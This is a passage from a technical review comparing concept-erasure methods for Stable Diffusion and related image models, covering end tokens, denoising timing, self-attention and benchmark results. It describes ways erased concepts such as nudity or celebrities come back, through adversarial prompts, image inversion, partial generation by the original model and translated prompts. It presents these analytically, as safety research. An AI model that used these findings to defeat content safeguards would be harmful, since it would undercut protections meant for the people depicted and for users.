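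Stable Diffusion XL has two text encoders that use different pad tokens, as Clement points out in *different pad tokens across tokenizers results in errors*. A *tokenizer config* copied from the base model lists the end token as the first encoder's pad token. Ozaki's *special tokens map*, from a model of the same type, lists the exclamation mark for the second.

| Model | Padding token | Where the experiments find the prompt's meaning |
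|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | End token | The end token and its copies, with overlap in the words |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Exclamation mark (presumably) | The end token and the words |
| Stable Diffusion XL | End token in one encoder, exclamation mark in the other | The end token and the words |

CLIP's training rewards a good summary at the end token and doesn't reward anything at later positions. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills those positions with more end tokens, the encoder probably processes each one as the end of the text and produces another summary. Filling them with exclamation marks probably doesn't have this effect. If so, both groups of experiments find the meaning in the same kind of token, and the models differ in how many of those tokens they have.

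Stable Diffusion XL doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Its first encoder pads with end tokens, so half of the model's padding should contain summaries, yet *Padding Tone* finds that the model ignores padding. Perhaps the denoiser learned to rely on the first end token because the second encoder provides nothing after it. None of these experiments changes the padding token while holding the rest of the model fixed, so the explanation remains an inference.

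### What a loss on the concept tokens leaves open

MACE edits Stable Diffusion 1.4, where a loss on the cross-attention columns for "puppy" doesn't cover about 70 end tokens. The model can draw a puppy from these end tokens without using the columns for the word.

The obvious remedy is to add the end token to the loss, which Forget-Me-Not's code offers as an option. This may also lower attention to the copies of the end token, because their embeddings are similar to the first one's and a change to the key matrix should affect them similarly.

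When Yi and colleagues gave one prompt's end tokens the keys of another's, the pictures hardly changed, which suggests that these keys work much the same way in every prompt. Suppressing attention to the end tokens for one concept is therefore likely to affect unrelated prompts, which also depend on their end tokens. A preservation term on other prompts would limit the damage, but it would work directly against the erasure if the keys are too alike to tell apart.

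Changing the end token's contribution looks more promising because its values differ from prompt to prompt. Chen and colleagues did this for sexual content in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wrote 300 prompts with the concept and 300 matching ones with a safe alternative, such as "a person wearing clothes". They solved for new key and value matrices that give the first end token of each unsafe prompt keys and values similar to those of its safe counterpart. The equation has the same form as MACE's refinement, including a term that protects other prompts.

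They compared this with rewriting the keywords themselves. The percentages are the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity, for 931 prompts written by ordinary users and for four sets of prompts designed to defeat erasure. FID measures how much the pictures for everyday captions differ from the original model's, so lower is better.

| Embeddings rewritten | User prompts (%) | Adversarial prompts, average (%) | FID | CLIP score, everyday captions |
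|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.69 | 70.06 | – | 30.97 |
| Keywords | 22.8 | 53.09 | 11.32 | 30.71 |
| First end token | 5.05 | 9.79 | 11.94 | 30.69 |
| Keywords and first end token | 6.34 | 10.27 | 12.34 | 30.35 |

Rewriting one end token removes far more sexual content than rewriting the keywords, and the two degrade images from everyday captions by almost the same amount. The comparison favours the end token somewhat, because many of these prompts imply sexual content without using any of the keywords. The gap could be smaller for a celebrity named in the prompt. Still, the result suggests that MACE's refinement should include the end token explicitly.

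MACE rewrites words, which is useful in longer prompts, where Li and colleagues found that glasses can still appear in the image after both their name and the end tokens are blanked. An edit that covers every word after the concept has to remove the puppy from "puppy on the grass" and keep the grass. Matched prompts that differ only in the concept help, because the replacement embeddings still describe the grass. When a prompt combines the concept with things that aren't in the matched prompts, the edit has to generalise, and if it generalises wrongly, it changes parts of the picture that the user wanted.

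In FLUX, the padding tokens hold almost no information when they leave the text encoder, but they pick it up during denoising. Cleaning the encoded prompt would therefore not keep the padding clear, and a loss that covers only the concept's name would miss whatever the model adds to the padding later.

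## Timing and self-attention: what the image carries forward without the text

Residual information in the end tokens still has to pass through cross-attention to reach the image, but a concept can also persist through the image itself. At each step, the denoiser starts from the picture that the previous step produced. If that picture already contains the rough shape of a puppy, the convolutions and self-attention layers can finish the puppy with little help from the text. The attention losses of Forget-Me-Not and MACE don't penalise this.

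### When the prompt matters

Yi and colleagues measured how long Stable Diffusion 1.5 needs its prompt. They generated pictures for 30,000 everyday captions in 50 steps, using only the empty-prompt prediction for the last part of each run. They then compared the results with pictures made with the prompt throughout:

| Final steps without the prompt | Timesteps affected | Similarity to the picture made with the full prompt | CLIP score with the prompt |
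|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.000 | 31.04 |
| 10 | below 200 | 0.998 | 31.00 |
| 20 | below 400 | 0.996 | 30.89 |
| 30 | below 600 | 0.971 | 30.49 |
| 40 | below 800 | 0.838 | 28.17 |
| All 50 | all | 0.539 | 16.68 |

Dropping the prompt for the last 20 steps barely changes this measure, and dropping it for the last 30 changes it slightly. Pictures made without any prompt are unrelated to the caption, so their score of 0.539 is effectively the bottom of the scale. Pictures made with the prompt present for only the first 10 steps keep 80 per cent of what the prompt adds to the CLIP score.

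The end tokens act just as early. When Yi and colleagues swapped in another prompt's end tokens for only the first few steps, the pictures matched that prompt almost as well as when the swap lasted for every step.

This is partly because the sampler recovers an image's broad shape before its detail. The shape is in the low frequencies, where natural images have most of their power, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. Adding noise therefore hides the detail before the shape, and removing the noise reverses that order.

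The other part concerns guidance, which uses the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. This difference approximates $\nabla_x \log p(c\mid x_t)$, the direction in which the noisy picture $x_t$ would fit the prompt $c$ better. It is small once the picture fits the prompt, and Yi and colleagues found that it shrinks during sampling. If $x_t$ already makes a puppy nearly certain, the word "puppy" contributes little to the guidance, so suppressing it has little effect.

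Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They compared what the cross-attention layers produced at consecutive steps for 1,000 captions, and the difference approached zero within 5 to 10 of 25 steps. (They call these quantities cross-attention maps, but their formula multiplies the weights by the values, so they are the layers' outputs.)

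A constant output could still be necessary at every step, so Liu and colleagues also tested replacing the prompt with an empty one. Replacing it after step 10 had no visible effect on a picture of an astronaut riding a horse, but replacing it during the first 10 steps clearly changed the picture.

The timing depends on the model. In Yi and colleagues' test of PixArt-Alpha, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, removing the prompt for the last 20 steps lowered similarity to 0.935, and removing it for the last 30 lowered it to 0.744.

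### What takes over from the text

Liu and colleagues also measured the role of self-attention directly. Removing it badly damages the picture, so they stored the layers' outputs and reused them for several steps at a time. They reasoned that if the picture survived this, fresh self-attention mattered little at that stage. Reuse did only minor harm early in the run, after two normal steps, and more harm later. Self-attention therefore matters most late in the run, when the text has the least influence.

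This experiment measures how much the picture as a whole depends on self-attention. It doesn't follow a specific concept through the layers, and it leaves out the convolutions. We can therefore only infer that these layers complete an erased concept, but the inference is reasonable given how diffusion models are trained. Without a prompt, the best noise prediction corresponds to an average over all the clean pictures that could be under the noise. When $x_t$ has the outline of a puppy, most of those pictures show puppies, so a well-trained model moves the image towards a puppy even without a prompt.

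MACE leaves most of the model's ability to carry the image forward without the text intact. The empty prompt also passes through the edited key and value matrices, but it contains no concept tokens, so its keys and values should change little. Forget-Me-Not also leaves most of this ability intact, unless users train the whole U-Net.

*SafeGen* (2024) edits the self-attention layers, which process only image features, to remove sexually explicit imagery regardless of the prompt. It reports better results than eight other methods, which suggests that at least some of the model's knowledge of such imagery depends on these layers.

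### Why MACE can train late and still erase

MACE trains mostly on timesteps between 200 and 400, which correspond to steps 31 to 40 of a 50-step run. Yi and colleagues found that removing the entire prompt from step 31 onwards changed almost nothing in the image, so an edit that took effect only during those steps should erase very little. Few pictures of MACE's 100 target celebrities remain recognisable, so its edit probably also takes effect at earlier steps.

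The contradiction disappears because the edited matrices act at every step, whatever timesteps the training used. Most of the erasure presumably happens early in sampling, at noise levels that the LoRA training almost never covered. The closed-form refinement doesn't involve timesteps, so it also acts from the first step.

This complicates Lu and colleagues' reason for the window, which is to spare the target's namesakes by leaving the early steps largely unaffected. If those steps were unaffected and the prompt has most of its effect by $t=400$, the target would survive too.

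The window could still help for a different reason. At $t=300$, the image features already show a recognisable face, so training reduces the match between the name and that face's features, whereas at $t=900$ it would reduce the match between the name and a vague outline. Training in the window still changes the early steps, but perhaps less for images of other people, which would fit MACE's ablation results.

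A serious doubt about this reading is that facial identity could depend on the prompt for longer than the overall picture does, as Lu and colleagues assume. Yi and colleagues used captions that describe everyday scenes and rarely name anyone, and their similarity score may barely differ between images of two different middle-aged men. A simple test would use the edited model only above $t=400$ or only below it, use the original for the other steps, and count the recognised faces. Neither paper reports this test.

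### Finishing a picture that another model began

Several studies test whether the image itself can bring back an erased concept by giving an erased model a picture that already contains part of it. In *Unlearning or Concealment?*, Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) used the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the first part of a 100-step run and an erased model for the rest, with the same prompt. Of the two ESD variants they tested, ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and ESD-u trains the layers that don't read the prompt. ESD-x completed a picture in Van Gogh's style after the original model had run for 25 per cent of the steps. With ESD-u, nudity returned after only 8.9 per cent. Explicit content also returned in some cases with SafeGen, which edits self-attention, so editing those layers doesn't reliably stop the image from bringing the concept back.

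Sharma and colleagues also state as a proposition that, for some share of steps done by the original model, the concept comes back with high probability. This is true but is weak evidence about erasure, because an original model that has done 99 per cent of the steps has drawn nearly the whole picture. The useful questions are how small the share can be and whether a model without the concept would finish the picture the same way.

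In a study by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, the original model did the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the erased model did the rest. An image classifier then looked for the target concept in the finished picture. The unedited model scored 78.0 per cent. For comparison, the study's table also shows how the erased model does when it starts from random noise and is given the concept's name, and how accurate it is on unrelated concepts.

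| Method | Target found, name only (%) | Target found, 5 steps by original (%) | Target found, 10 steps by original (%) | Accuracy on unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
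| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

MACE's algebra builds on Unified Concept Editing (UCE). RECE extends this kind of edit by repeatedly removing embeddings that still produce the concept. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them. Both RECE and STEREO directly lower the model's likelihood of producing the concept.

The handover happens after only 5 of 50 sampling steps, at $t=900$. At that point in Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the clean picture has a weight of about 0.12 and the noise has a weight of 0.99. That faint trace of the picture is enough to raise UCE's rate from 4.4 to 42.7 per cent. The outcome must also depend on the second model, because the gradient-ascent model gets the same kind of start but finishes the concept only 3.2 per cent of the time. Gradient ascent also damages unrelated concepts, but not enough to explain such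 a low rate.

The two ESD variants allow a rough comparison between layers. After 10 borrowed steps, the concept returned in 54.8 per cent of pictures when training had changed only cross-attention and in 36.9 per cent when it had changed the other layers. One would expect this difference if convolutions and self-attention contribute much to completing the concept. The gap was much smaller after 5 steps, so the evidence is modest.

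Neither study includes Forget-Me-Not or MACE, so neither provides direct evidence about attention suppression. UCE is the closest substitute for MACE, since both edit only the key and value matrices of cross-attention. MACE would probably also complete a half-finished picture, but exactly how often is hard to predict. Its edits also change how the prompt affects the remaining steps.

Someone who has the original model doesn't need to pass its pictures to an erased one, so these tests are mainly diagnostic. Inpainting, which fills in a missing region of a picture, is closer to ordinary use. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues masked part of a picture of the target and had each model fill it in. The classifier recognised the target in 69.1 per cent of pictures from UCE and 77.7 per cent from the unedited model. But it was given the whole picture, including the part outside the mask, and it recognised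 the target in 61.7 per cent of pictures even with gradient ascent.

The CLIP score inside the mask is more informative. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO, so UCE's fillings matched the concept better than STEREO's but less well than the unedited model's.

### Starting from noise that encodes the concept

Image-editing software can also run the sampler backwards from a finished picture to compute the noise that would produce it, a process called inversion. This noise can look random and still encode the picture. The software then runs the sampler forwards from the noise, usually with a changed prompt.

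Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, used inversion to test ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts. With ordinary prompts naming objects such as airplanes, an object detector found the target in 26.5 per cent of ESD's pictures and 18.5 per cent of UCE's. When the erased model was used to invert a picture of the target and then regenerate it with an empty prompt, which could not have supplied the concept, the rate exceeded 90 per cent for methods without adversarial training.

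Forget-Me-Not is the only attention suppression method with a direct test of this kind. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) inverted pictures of six targets through models edited with nine different methods. For all six targets, a classifier found the target in the same share of regenerated pictures from the Forget-Me-Not model as from the unedited model. That share was 96 per cent for churches, 88 per cent for Van Gogh's style and 100 per cent for nudity. Reconstruction quality was also nearly identical.

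This may be weaker evidence than it looks that Forget-Me-Not leaves the concept in the model, because inversion may be too powerful a test. Running a deterministic sampler backwards and then forwards through one model approximately returns the starting picture, and this might work even for objects the model has never seen. The other methods also scored about the same as the unedited model, even though tests like the one by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues can find large differences between methods.

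Rusanovsky and colleagues recognised the problem and tried a control in which they cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result. The reconstruction was much worse, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels compared with 26.3 for the intact picture. Inversion therefore depends on what the model has learned about how pictures usually look, but the control doesn't show that it depends on what the model has learned about churches. A picture of something absent from the training data would be a better test.

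They also argue that the recovered noise is likely under the Gaussian distribution from which the sampler draws, so the concept remains within the model's normal range. Their likelihood is

$$-\log p(z)=\frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi+\frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$$

where $z$ is the noise and $k=16{,}384$ is the number of values in it. The only part that varies is the length of $z$. Noise with a normal length can still have a faint picture hidden in it, a pattern that random sampling would almost never produce. The measure therefore gives no estimate of how often a user would get a church by chance.

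Ordinary random noise sometimes brings back an erased concept. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) reports that the same ESD or Receler model can suppress or produce the target for the same prompt, depending on the initial noise. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues added extra noise after each denoising step, tried several amounts, and kept the picture that best matched the target. A classifier found the concept in 21.9 per cent of UCE's pictures and 30.7 per cent of ESD-x's. Choosing the best attempt inflates these rates, but the method doesn't optimise the prompt or give the model a picture.

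### Acting on the picture

Some methods look for the concept in the partly generated image. *Concept Corrector* (2025) checks at $0.8T$ and $0.4T$, after 10 and 30 of 50 steps, and removes the concept if found. Weng and colleagues use the original model's attention maps to locate the concept, then replace that region with fresh noise. This reduces by up to 40 per cent the rate at which concepts return after inversion, which supports the view that the noisy image carries the concept. Both methods run during generation and leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the model can remove either method. Weng and colleagues' method also needs a copy of the unerased model.

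A training loss can build similar protection into the weights. Unlike MACE's loss, Forget-Me-Not's visual denoising loss trains the model to turn a noisy picture of the target into something else, which works directly against completing that picture. The protection may not extend to an empty prompt if the training always names the concept. The test by Rusanovsky and colleagues probably doesn't cover the visual denoising loss, since Forget-Me-Not's public code contains only the attention loss.

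## Does the concept stop appearing? Benchmark results

The most direct test of an erasure is to prompt the model for the concept by name and count how often it appears. A high count means the erasure failed, but a low count could reflect either removal of the concept or a weaker link between prompt and image. In published comparisons, Forget-Me-Not mostly gets high counts. MACE gets low counts when the prompt names the target and higher ones when the prompt only describes it.

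### MACE against other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Lu and colleagues compared MACE with Forget-Me-Not and several other methods. For objects, they used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, and trained ten models per method, each to erase one class. Every model then drew 200 pictures of its erased class from prompts like "a photo of the airplane". It also drew 200 for each of three synonyms (such as "aircraft", "plane" and "jet") and 200 for each of the nine other classes. CLIP classified the pictures, and the table gives its average accuracy:

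| Method | Erased class (%) | Synonyms (%) | Nine other classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.63 | 83.64 | 98.63 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 96.96 | 82.56 | 96.73 |
| AC | 98.34 | 83.38 | 98.56 |
| UCE | 13.54 | 23.18 | 98.45 |
| ESD-u | 18.27 | 16.26 | 86.76 |
| MACE | 8.49 | 10.53 | 97.35 |

AC trains the model to treat the target as a replacement concept. (With 200 pictures, a plain percentage would be a multiple of 0.5. Almost none of the scores for single classes are, so they may be average probabilities instead of shares of pictures.)

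Forget-Me-Not lowered accuracy on the erased class by less than two points on average. Its largest effect was on "frog", where accuracy fell from 99.93 to 91.60 per cent. Training also changed the models in ways that the average for synonyms hides. Accuracy on the synonyms of "frog" fell from 92.04 to 63.61 per cent, while accuracy on those of "ship" rose from 64.16 to 96.75. So a model trained to ignore the word "ship" drew recognisable ships more often than before when the prompt was "vessel", "boat" or "watercraft". Lu and colleagues don't discuss these shifts, remarking only that Forget-Me-Not and AC can remove specific features of a subject but don't stop the subject from appearing.

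The test for explicit content used 4,703 prompts, on which the original model produced 743 exposed body parts. After the phrases "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" were erased, the detector found 424 with Forget-Me-Not and 111 with MACE. Leaving out feet and armpits, which are less clearly explicit, the count fell from 532 to 322 with Forget-Me-Not, a drop of about two fifths, and to 55 with MACE, a drop of about nine tenths. But erasure also made MACE worse on everyday captions, where its CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 29.41, the lowest of any method in the comparison. Forget-Me-Not's fell to 30.39.

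Lu and colleagues erased the styles of 100 artists together and used CLIP scores to measure how well the pictures matched prompts such as "Image in the style of Claude Monet". With MACE, the score fell from 29.63 to 22.59 for the erased artists and only from 28.90 to 28.58 for 100 other artists. Strangely, Forget-Me-Not's scores were exactly the same as the original model's, 29.63 and 28.90.

These numbers could mean that the erasure had no effect, or they could come from a mistake such as scoring pictures from the unedited model. On 30,000 everyday captions, Forget-Me-Not's scores differ slightly from the original's (31.31 against 31.34 for CLIP, 13.99 against 14.04 for FID), so the training seems to have changed the weights. It would be odd for that change to affect the scores for everyday captions but leave both scores for artists the same to two decimal places, when half of those artists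 were the targets. We can't tell what happened from the table alone, so it is weak evidence that Forget-Me-Not can't erase a style, and even weaker evidence about erasing one style at a time.

### Why Forget-Me-Not looked better in its own paper

Zhang and colleagues support their method with sample pictures and the Memorization Score. To compute the score, they run textual inversion twice on the same pictures of the target, once with the original model and once with the edited one. They pass each resulting token through the text encoder and take the cosine similarity between its summary embedding and that of the concept's name. They count a lower similarity for the edited model as forgetting. Among their seven concepts, the score fell most for Van Gogh, from 0.916 to 0.684, and least for "horse", from 0.877 to 0.808.

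This score doesn't measure how often the concept still appears. A fall of 0.07 for "horse" is possible even if the model still draws a horse every time. In Lu and colleagues' test it nearly always did, with CLIP's accuracy on "horse" at 99.63 per cent after the erasure, compared with 99.78 before. So some of the gap between the two papers comes from measuring different things. The sample pictures are also a much narrower test than a benchmark. For nudity, Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a single prompt, "a photo of naked", and trained on eight pictures generated from that prompt.

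Tuning probably accounts for more of the gap. Forget-Me-Not may need different settings for each concept, but Lu and colleagues ran it with its recommended settings, while they tuned MACE for individual object classes. To erase many concepts, they trained Forget-Me-Not on all of them in parallel, after preliminary tests in which neither parallel nor sequential training worked well without further tuning. A user who wants one good erasure would tune Forget-Me-Not too, so its scores understate what it can do when tuned. The scores may still be a fair measure of how well it works when someone applies it to a hundred concepts.

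Whether an erasure counts as successful also depends on the classifier. When Forget-Me-Not erases Elon Musk, the goal is a picture of some other man, which a face recogniser would count as a success. A classifier that only distinguishes categories would still label a different horse as a horse. An object therefore counts as erased only when the image no longer shows anything from its category, which is harder to achieve than changing a face.

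Lu and colleagues may also have had little reason to get the best results from a competing method. Their rerun wasn't unfair to every rival, since UCE did well on objects and ESD-u came close to MACE on explicit content. But a method that needs hand-tuning is especially likely to perform worse when someone else runs it with default settings.

### An independent test of both methods

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested both methods, neither of which they designed. Their benchmark covers 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. They referred to each concept by its name, by synonyms and by descriptions that avoid the name. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail and a playful demeanor" for "dog". As a check, four native English speakers matched each description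 in a sample to one of five concepts and chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

Wei and colleagues generated 30 pictures per prompt and checked them for the concept with a detector suited to its category. They report the share of pictures without the target, but the table gives the share with it, so lower is better in the first two columns of figures. The last two columns show how often the models drew other concepts when prompted for them. Wei and colleagues ran MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Forget-Me-Not on 2.1, so each method needs its own baseline.

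| Category and model | Target found, name (%) | Target found, long description (%) | Random other concepts drawn (%) | Similar other concepts drawn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: original 1.4 | 94.3 | 76.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Objects: MACE | 1.4 | 29.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 |
| Objects: original 2.1 | 92.7 | 78.4 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| Objects: Forget-Me-Not | 94.2 | 78.8 | 75.0 | 80.3 |
| Celebrities: original 1.4 | 89.7 | 7.5 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
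| Celebrities: MACE | 2.7 | 2.4 | 89.9 | 89.5 |
| Celebrities: original 2.1 | 90.5 | 9.9 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
| Celebrities: Forget-Me-Not | 78.0 | 13.9 | 69.8 | 67.5 |
| Art styles: original 1.4 | 67.8 | 10.9 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| Art styles: MACE | 3.6 | 6.9 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| Art styles: original 2.1 | 52.5 | 10.1 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| Art styles: Forget-Me-Not | 23.8 | 11.6 | 17.2 | 19.3 |

Forget-Me-Not again failed to erase objects. It did better on celebrities and much better on art styles, which matches the order of its own Memorization Scores for "horse", Elon Musk and Van Gogh. The choice of classifier therefore explains only a little of its poor results. The celebrity detector identifies particular people, so a picture of someone else would have counted as a success, but the detector still found the target in 78 per cent of pictures.

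Much of the apparent erasure in these results is general damage to the model. Recognition of the erased art style fell by 55 per cent, but recognition of randomly chosen other styles fell by 68 per cent. For celebrities, recognition fell by 12.5 points for the target and 11.9 for random other people. Brand logos are the exception, with a drop of 18.6 points for the target and 10 for random other logos.

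The results for objects are hard to explain. After training against "dog", for example, the model drew dogs as reliably as before but failed more often on unrelated objects. Wei and colleagues report this damage but don't explain it, and their settings may be partly responsible. They trained for only 35 steps, Zhang and colleagues' figure for easy concepts, and their pipeline includes textual inversion, which had failed for "airplane". Although the text describes training only the cross-attention layers, the table of settings lists 866 million trained parameters, about the size of the whole U-Net. Zhang and colleagues had found that training the whole network ruins the model sooner. The results therefore independently confirm that Forget-Me-Not does badly without tuning, but they don't show how a carefully tuned version would do.

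MACE almost always suppressed the named target. When the prompt gave a long description of an object instead, the object still appeared in 29.5 per cent of pictures. With synonyms it appeared in 9.5 per cent, close to what Lu and colleagues had found. Some failures are to be expected, because neither the suppression loss nor the refinement trained directly on phrases like "wagging tail". But the original model drew the described object in 76.8 per cent of pictures, so MACE's edit often suppresses an object even when the prompt doesn't name it. This is plausible because the edit changes key and value matrices that all words share.

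Suppressing attention may contribute little to that wider effect. UCE, which has no attention loss, did slightly better than MACE on long descriptions, where the object still appeared in 26.2 per cent of pictures. It did much worse than MACE on names, at 17.4 per cent. The two methods also map objects to different replacements (UCE to a broader category, MACE to "sky"), so these differences can't be attributed to their losses alone. Descriptions of celebrities and art styles provide almost no evidence either way, because the original models rarely produced the right person or style from them.

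Erasure did the most damage to concepts similar to the target. With MACE, recognition of similar objects fell by 15 points and recognition of random ones by only 3. After the methods erased "bicycle", the generators had trouble drawing a motorcycle. Recognition of other celebrities rose after MACE, by 11 points for randomly chosen ones. It is not obvious why erasure would cause this improvement, so differences of around ten points in this benchmark may partly reflect how the researchers generated the pictures.

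#### How far to trust the detectors

Wei and colleagues also checked their object detector against pictures labelled by hand. They measured the share of object labels in a picture on which the detector and people agreed. Agreement was 0.970 for the unedited model but 0.681 for models edited with MACE. CLIP's agreement with people fell further, from 0.965 to 0.488. Edited models often draw ambiguous objects, which a detector trained on clear photographs labels poorly.

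Lu and colleagues' object test also uses CLIP as the classifier, though its task there was easier. The 90-point gap between Forget-Me-Not and MACE is too large for this kind of error to explain, but the error could explain a difference of a few points between MACE and UCE on a single class.

*UnlearnCanvas* partly solves this by fine-tuning both the image model and the classifiers on the same collection of stylised pictures, so the classifiers are trained to recognise the styles and objects that the model should draw. They could still misclassify the half-formed styles or objects that an edited model produces.

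Image quality is even harder to summarise in one number, and FID in this benchmark is a weak guide to whether the edited pictures look good. Wei and colleagues computed it against everyday photographs. On objects, MACE raised FID from 42.85 to 43.90 and Forget-Me-Not from 43.43 to 46.00, both small losses. UCE and ESD improved it by about eight points, but erasing an object such as a dog is unlikely to make a model draw better. For celebrities, the original model's score is 130, mostly because portraits don't resemble photographs of everyday scenes.

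### MACE with longer and more varied prompts

Most people write longer prompts than "a photo of the airplane". *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write about 10,000 prompts for each of 33 concepts, combining the concept with different settings and details. It tests seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including MACE but not Forget-Me-Not.

They also translated 1,000 prompts per concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. To check for damage to related concepts, they counted how often the model could still draw the 100 dictionary words closest to each target according to CLIP.

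| Category | Target found, English: original → MACE (%) | Target found, translated: original → MACE (%) | Related words drawn: original → MACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8 → 0.2 | 68.6 → 0.2 | 48.2 → 24.1 |
| Art styles | 63.8 → 19.6 | 43.8 → 7.5 | 69.8 → 46.9 |
| Characters and other intellectual property | 68.3 → 5.0 | 51.0 → 5.7 | 57.8 → 38.3 |
| Unsafe content | 64.7 → 34.4 | 32.2 → 35.4 | 60.9 → 13.3 |

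MACE almost eliminated recognisable celebrities in all six languages. Names are spelled much the same in each, so the concept tokens hardly change. Every method struggled with unsafe content, and Moon and colleagues suspect this is because people can ask for it in so many ways. MACE halved unsafe content on English prompts, but on translated prompts the edited model produced slightly more of it than the original. This is what one would expect from an edit that depends on particular English words.

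Erasing unsafe content with MACE also had the worst side effects. On everyday captions, a score that predicts how much people will like a picture, given its prompt, fell from 0.17 to −1.40, and FID rose from 13.2 to 22.2. When MACE erased the other three categories, the predicted score stayed near zero. Lu and colleagues' settings may explain some of this. For explicit content, they set the weight that protects other text to 0.0000007, compared with 0.0001 for celebrities, and protected no additional names. Their own comparison had already shown a lower CLIP score for everyday captions, though with a good FID.

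AC lowered the target's rate for celebrities here from 62.8 to 2.2 per cent, although it had appeared to do nothing to objects in Lu and colleagues' test. A failure on ten object classes with default settings is therefore weak evidence about how a method handles faces. The same caution applies to Forget-Me-Not, although *EMMA* found only modest gains for it on celebrities.

The damage to related words supports the worry about shared weight matrices. After MACE erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, the share of pictures with a recognisable banana fell from 80 to 40 per cent and the share with a lemon from 90 to 50. In one example from Moon and colleagues, the banana has the right shape but the wrong colour. They chose these words by hand and generated only ten pictures for each, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the average over all the related words also fell by about half.

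MACE is more precise within a single prompt. If a user asks for Mickey Mouse on a beach, the picture will probably still show the beach. Moon and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether pictures contained the things named in a prompt other than the target. The rate barely changed for celebrities (55.5 per cent before erasure and 54.4 after) and rose slightly for characters.

### Erased concepts and scattered attention

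If suppressing the attention map makes a concept disappear, the maps of successful and failed erasures should differ. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) compared these maps for MACE, UCE, RECE, ESD and two other methods. The study didn't test Forget-Me-Not, so MACE is the only method in it that trains on attention scores.

Saha and colleagues' prompts combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". After MACE had erased an object, CLIP still detected it in 28.7 per cent of pictures from prompts that named it, with or without such adjectives, compared with 92.7 per cent for the original model. The rate was low for the object's name alone and rose as the prompts moved further from it. The causal mask in CLIP's text encoder may explain this. In "red car", the embedding of "car" draws on "red", so it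 differs slightly from the one on which MACE trained. The edit also generalised poorly from a category to its subcategories. When the researchers erased "vehicle" and prompted for particular vehicles, CLIP classified 91.6 per cent of the pictures as vehicles.

Objects that should have survived did worse than in the other benchmarks. CLIP recognised them in 55.5 per cent of MACE's pictures, compared with 92.2 per cent of the original model's. Part of the difference from Lu and colleagues' 97 per cent must come from the harder prompts. When a prompt named an erased object, its attribute and a second object, the attribute appeared on the second object in 58.9 per cent of MACE's pictures, up from 35.0 per cent. After MACE erased "bench", for instance, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird.

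When the erased object still appeared, the attention map for its name was scattered across irrelevant parts of the picture, whereas the map was concentrated when the object was gone. Methods that failed to erase objects more often also tended to have more widely spread attention. Unedited models show the opposite pattern, with concentrated attention when the object is present and diffuse attention when it is missing.

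This correlation doesn't show that low attention causes erasure, because spread and strength are different quantities. Let $A_i$ be the weight that a token receives at image position $i$. A normalised measure of spread would normally depend on each position's share of the total:

$$p_i=\frac{A_i}{\sum_k A_k}$$

If training multiplied every $A_i$ by 0.01, the token would lose 99 per cent of its attention, but every $p_i$ would stay the same. An attention suppression loss lowers the $A_i$ without constraining how the remaining attention is distributed, so a low-attention map can be either concentrated or scattered.

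The comparison also covers only six methods, which differ in much more than their attention maps. RECE had both the lowest failure rate and a low spread, but it has no attention loss. Its success could come from changes to the value vectors, with the attention pattern as a by-product.

Causation could also run from the image to the attention map. Yi and colleagues' experiment with swapped end tokens showed that what the model draws helps determine where a token's attention goes. A concentrated map after a successful erasure may simply follow the outline of whatever replaced the target.

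To test whether an attention map causes an object to appear, one can change only the map and check whether the object disappears. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues did this for "glasses" in an unmodified model, and the glasses still appeared.

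## Tests of what the model still knows

Counting how many pictures show a concept can't show whether an edited model has lost the ability to draw it or only stopped responding to its name. Other tests check for that ability without using the name, for example by giving the model a half-finished picture to complete.

### The Memorization Score

Zhang and colleagues designed the Memorization Score to measure how an edit changes what the model retains of a concept. It compares the concept's name with the token that textual inversion finds for pictures of the concept, before and after the edit. A fall in the score is supposed to indicate forgetting. Textual inversion is partly random, so they average five runs.

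| Concept | Memorization Score, before → after | Change | CLIP score, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 0.943 → 0.848 | −0.095 | 0.308 → 0.285 | −0.023 |
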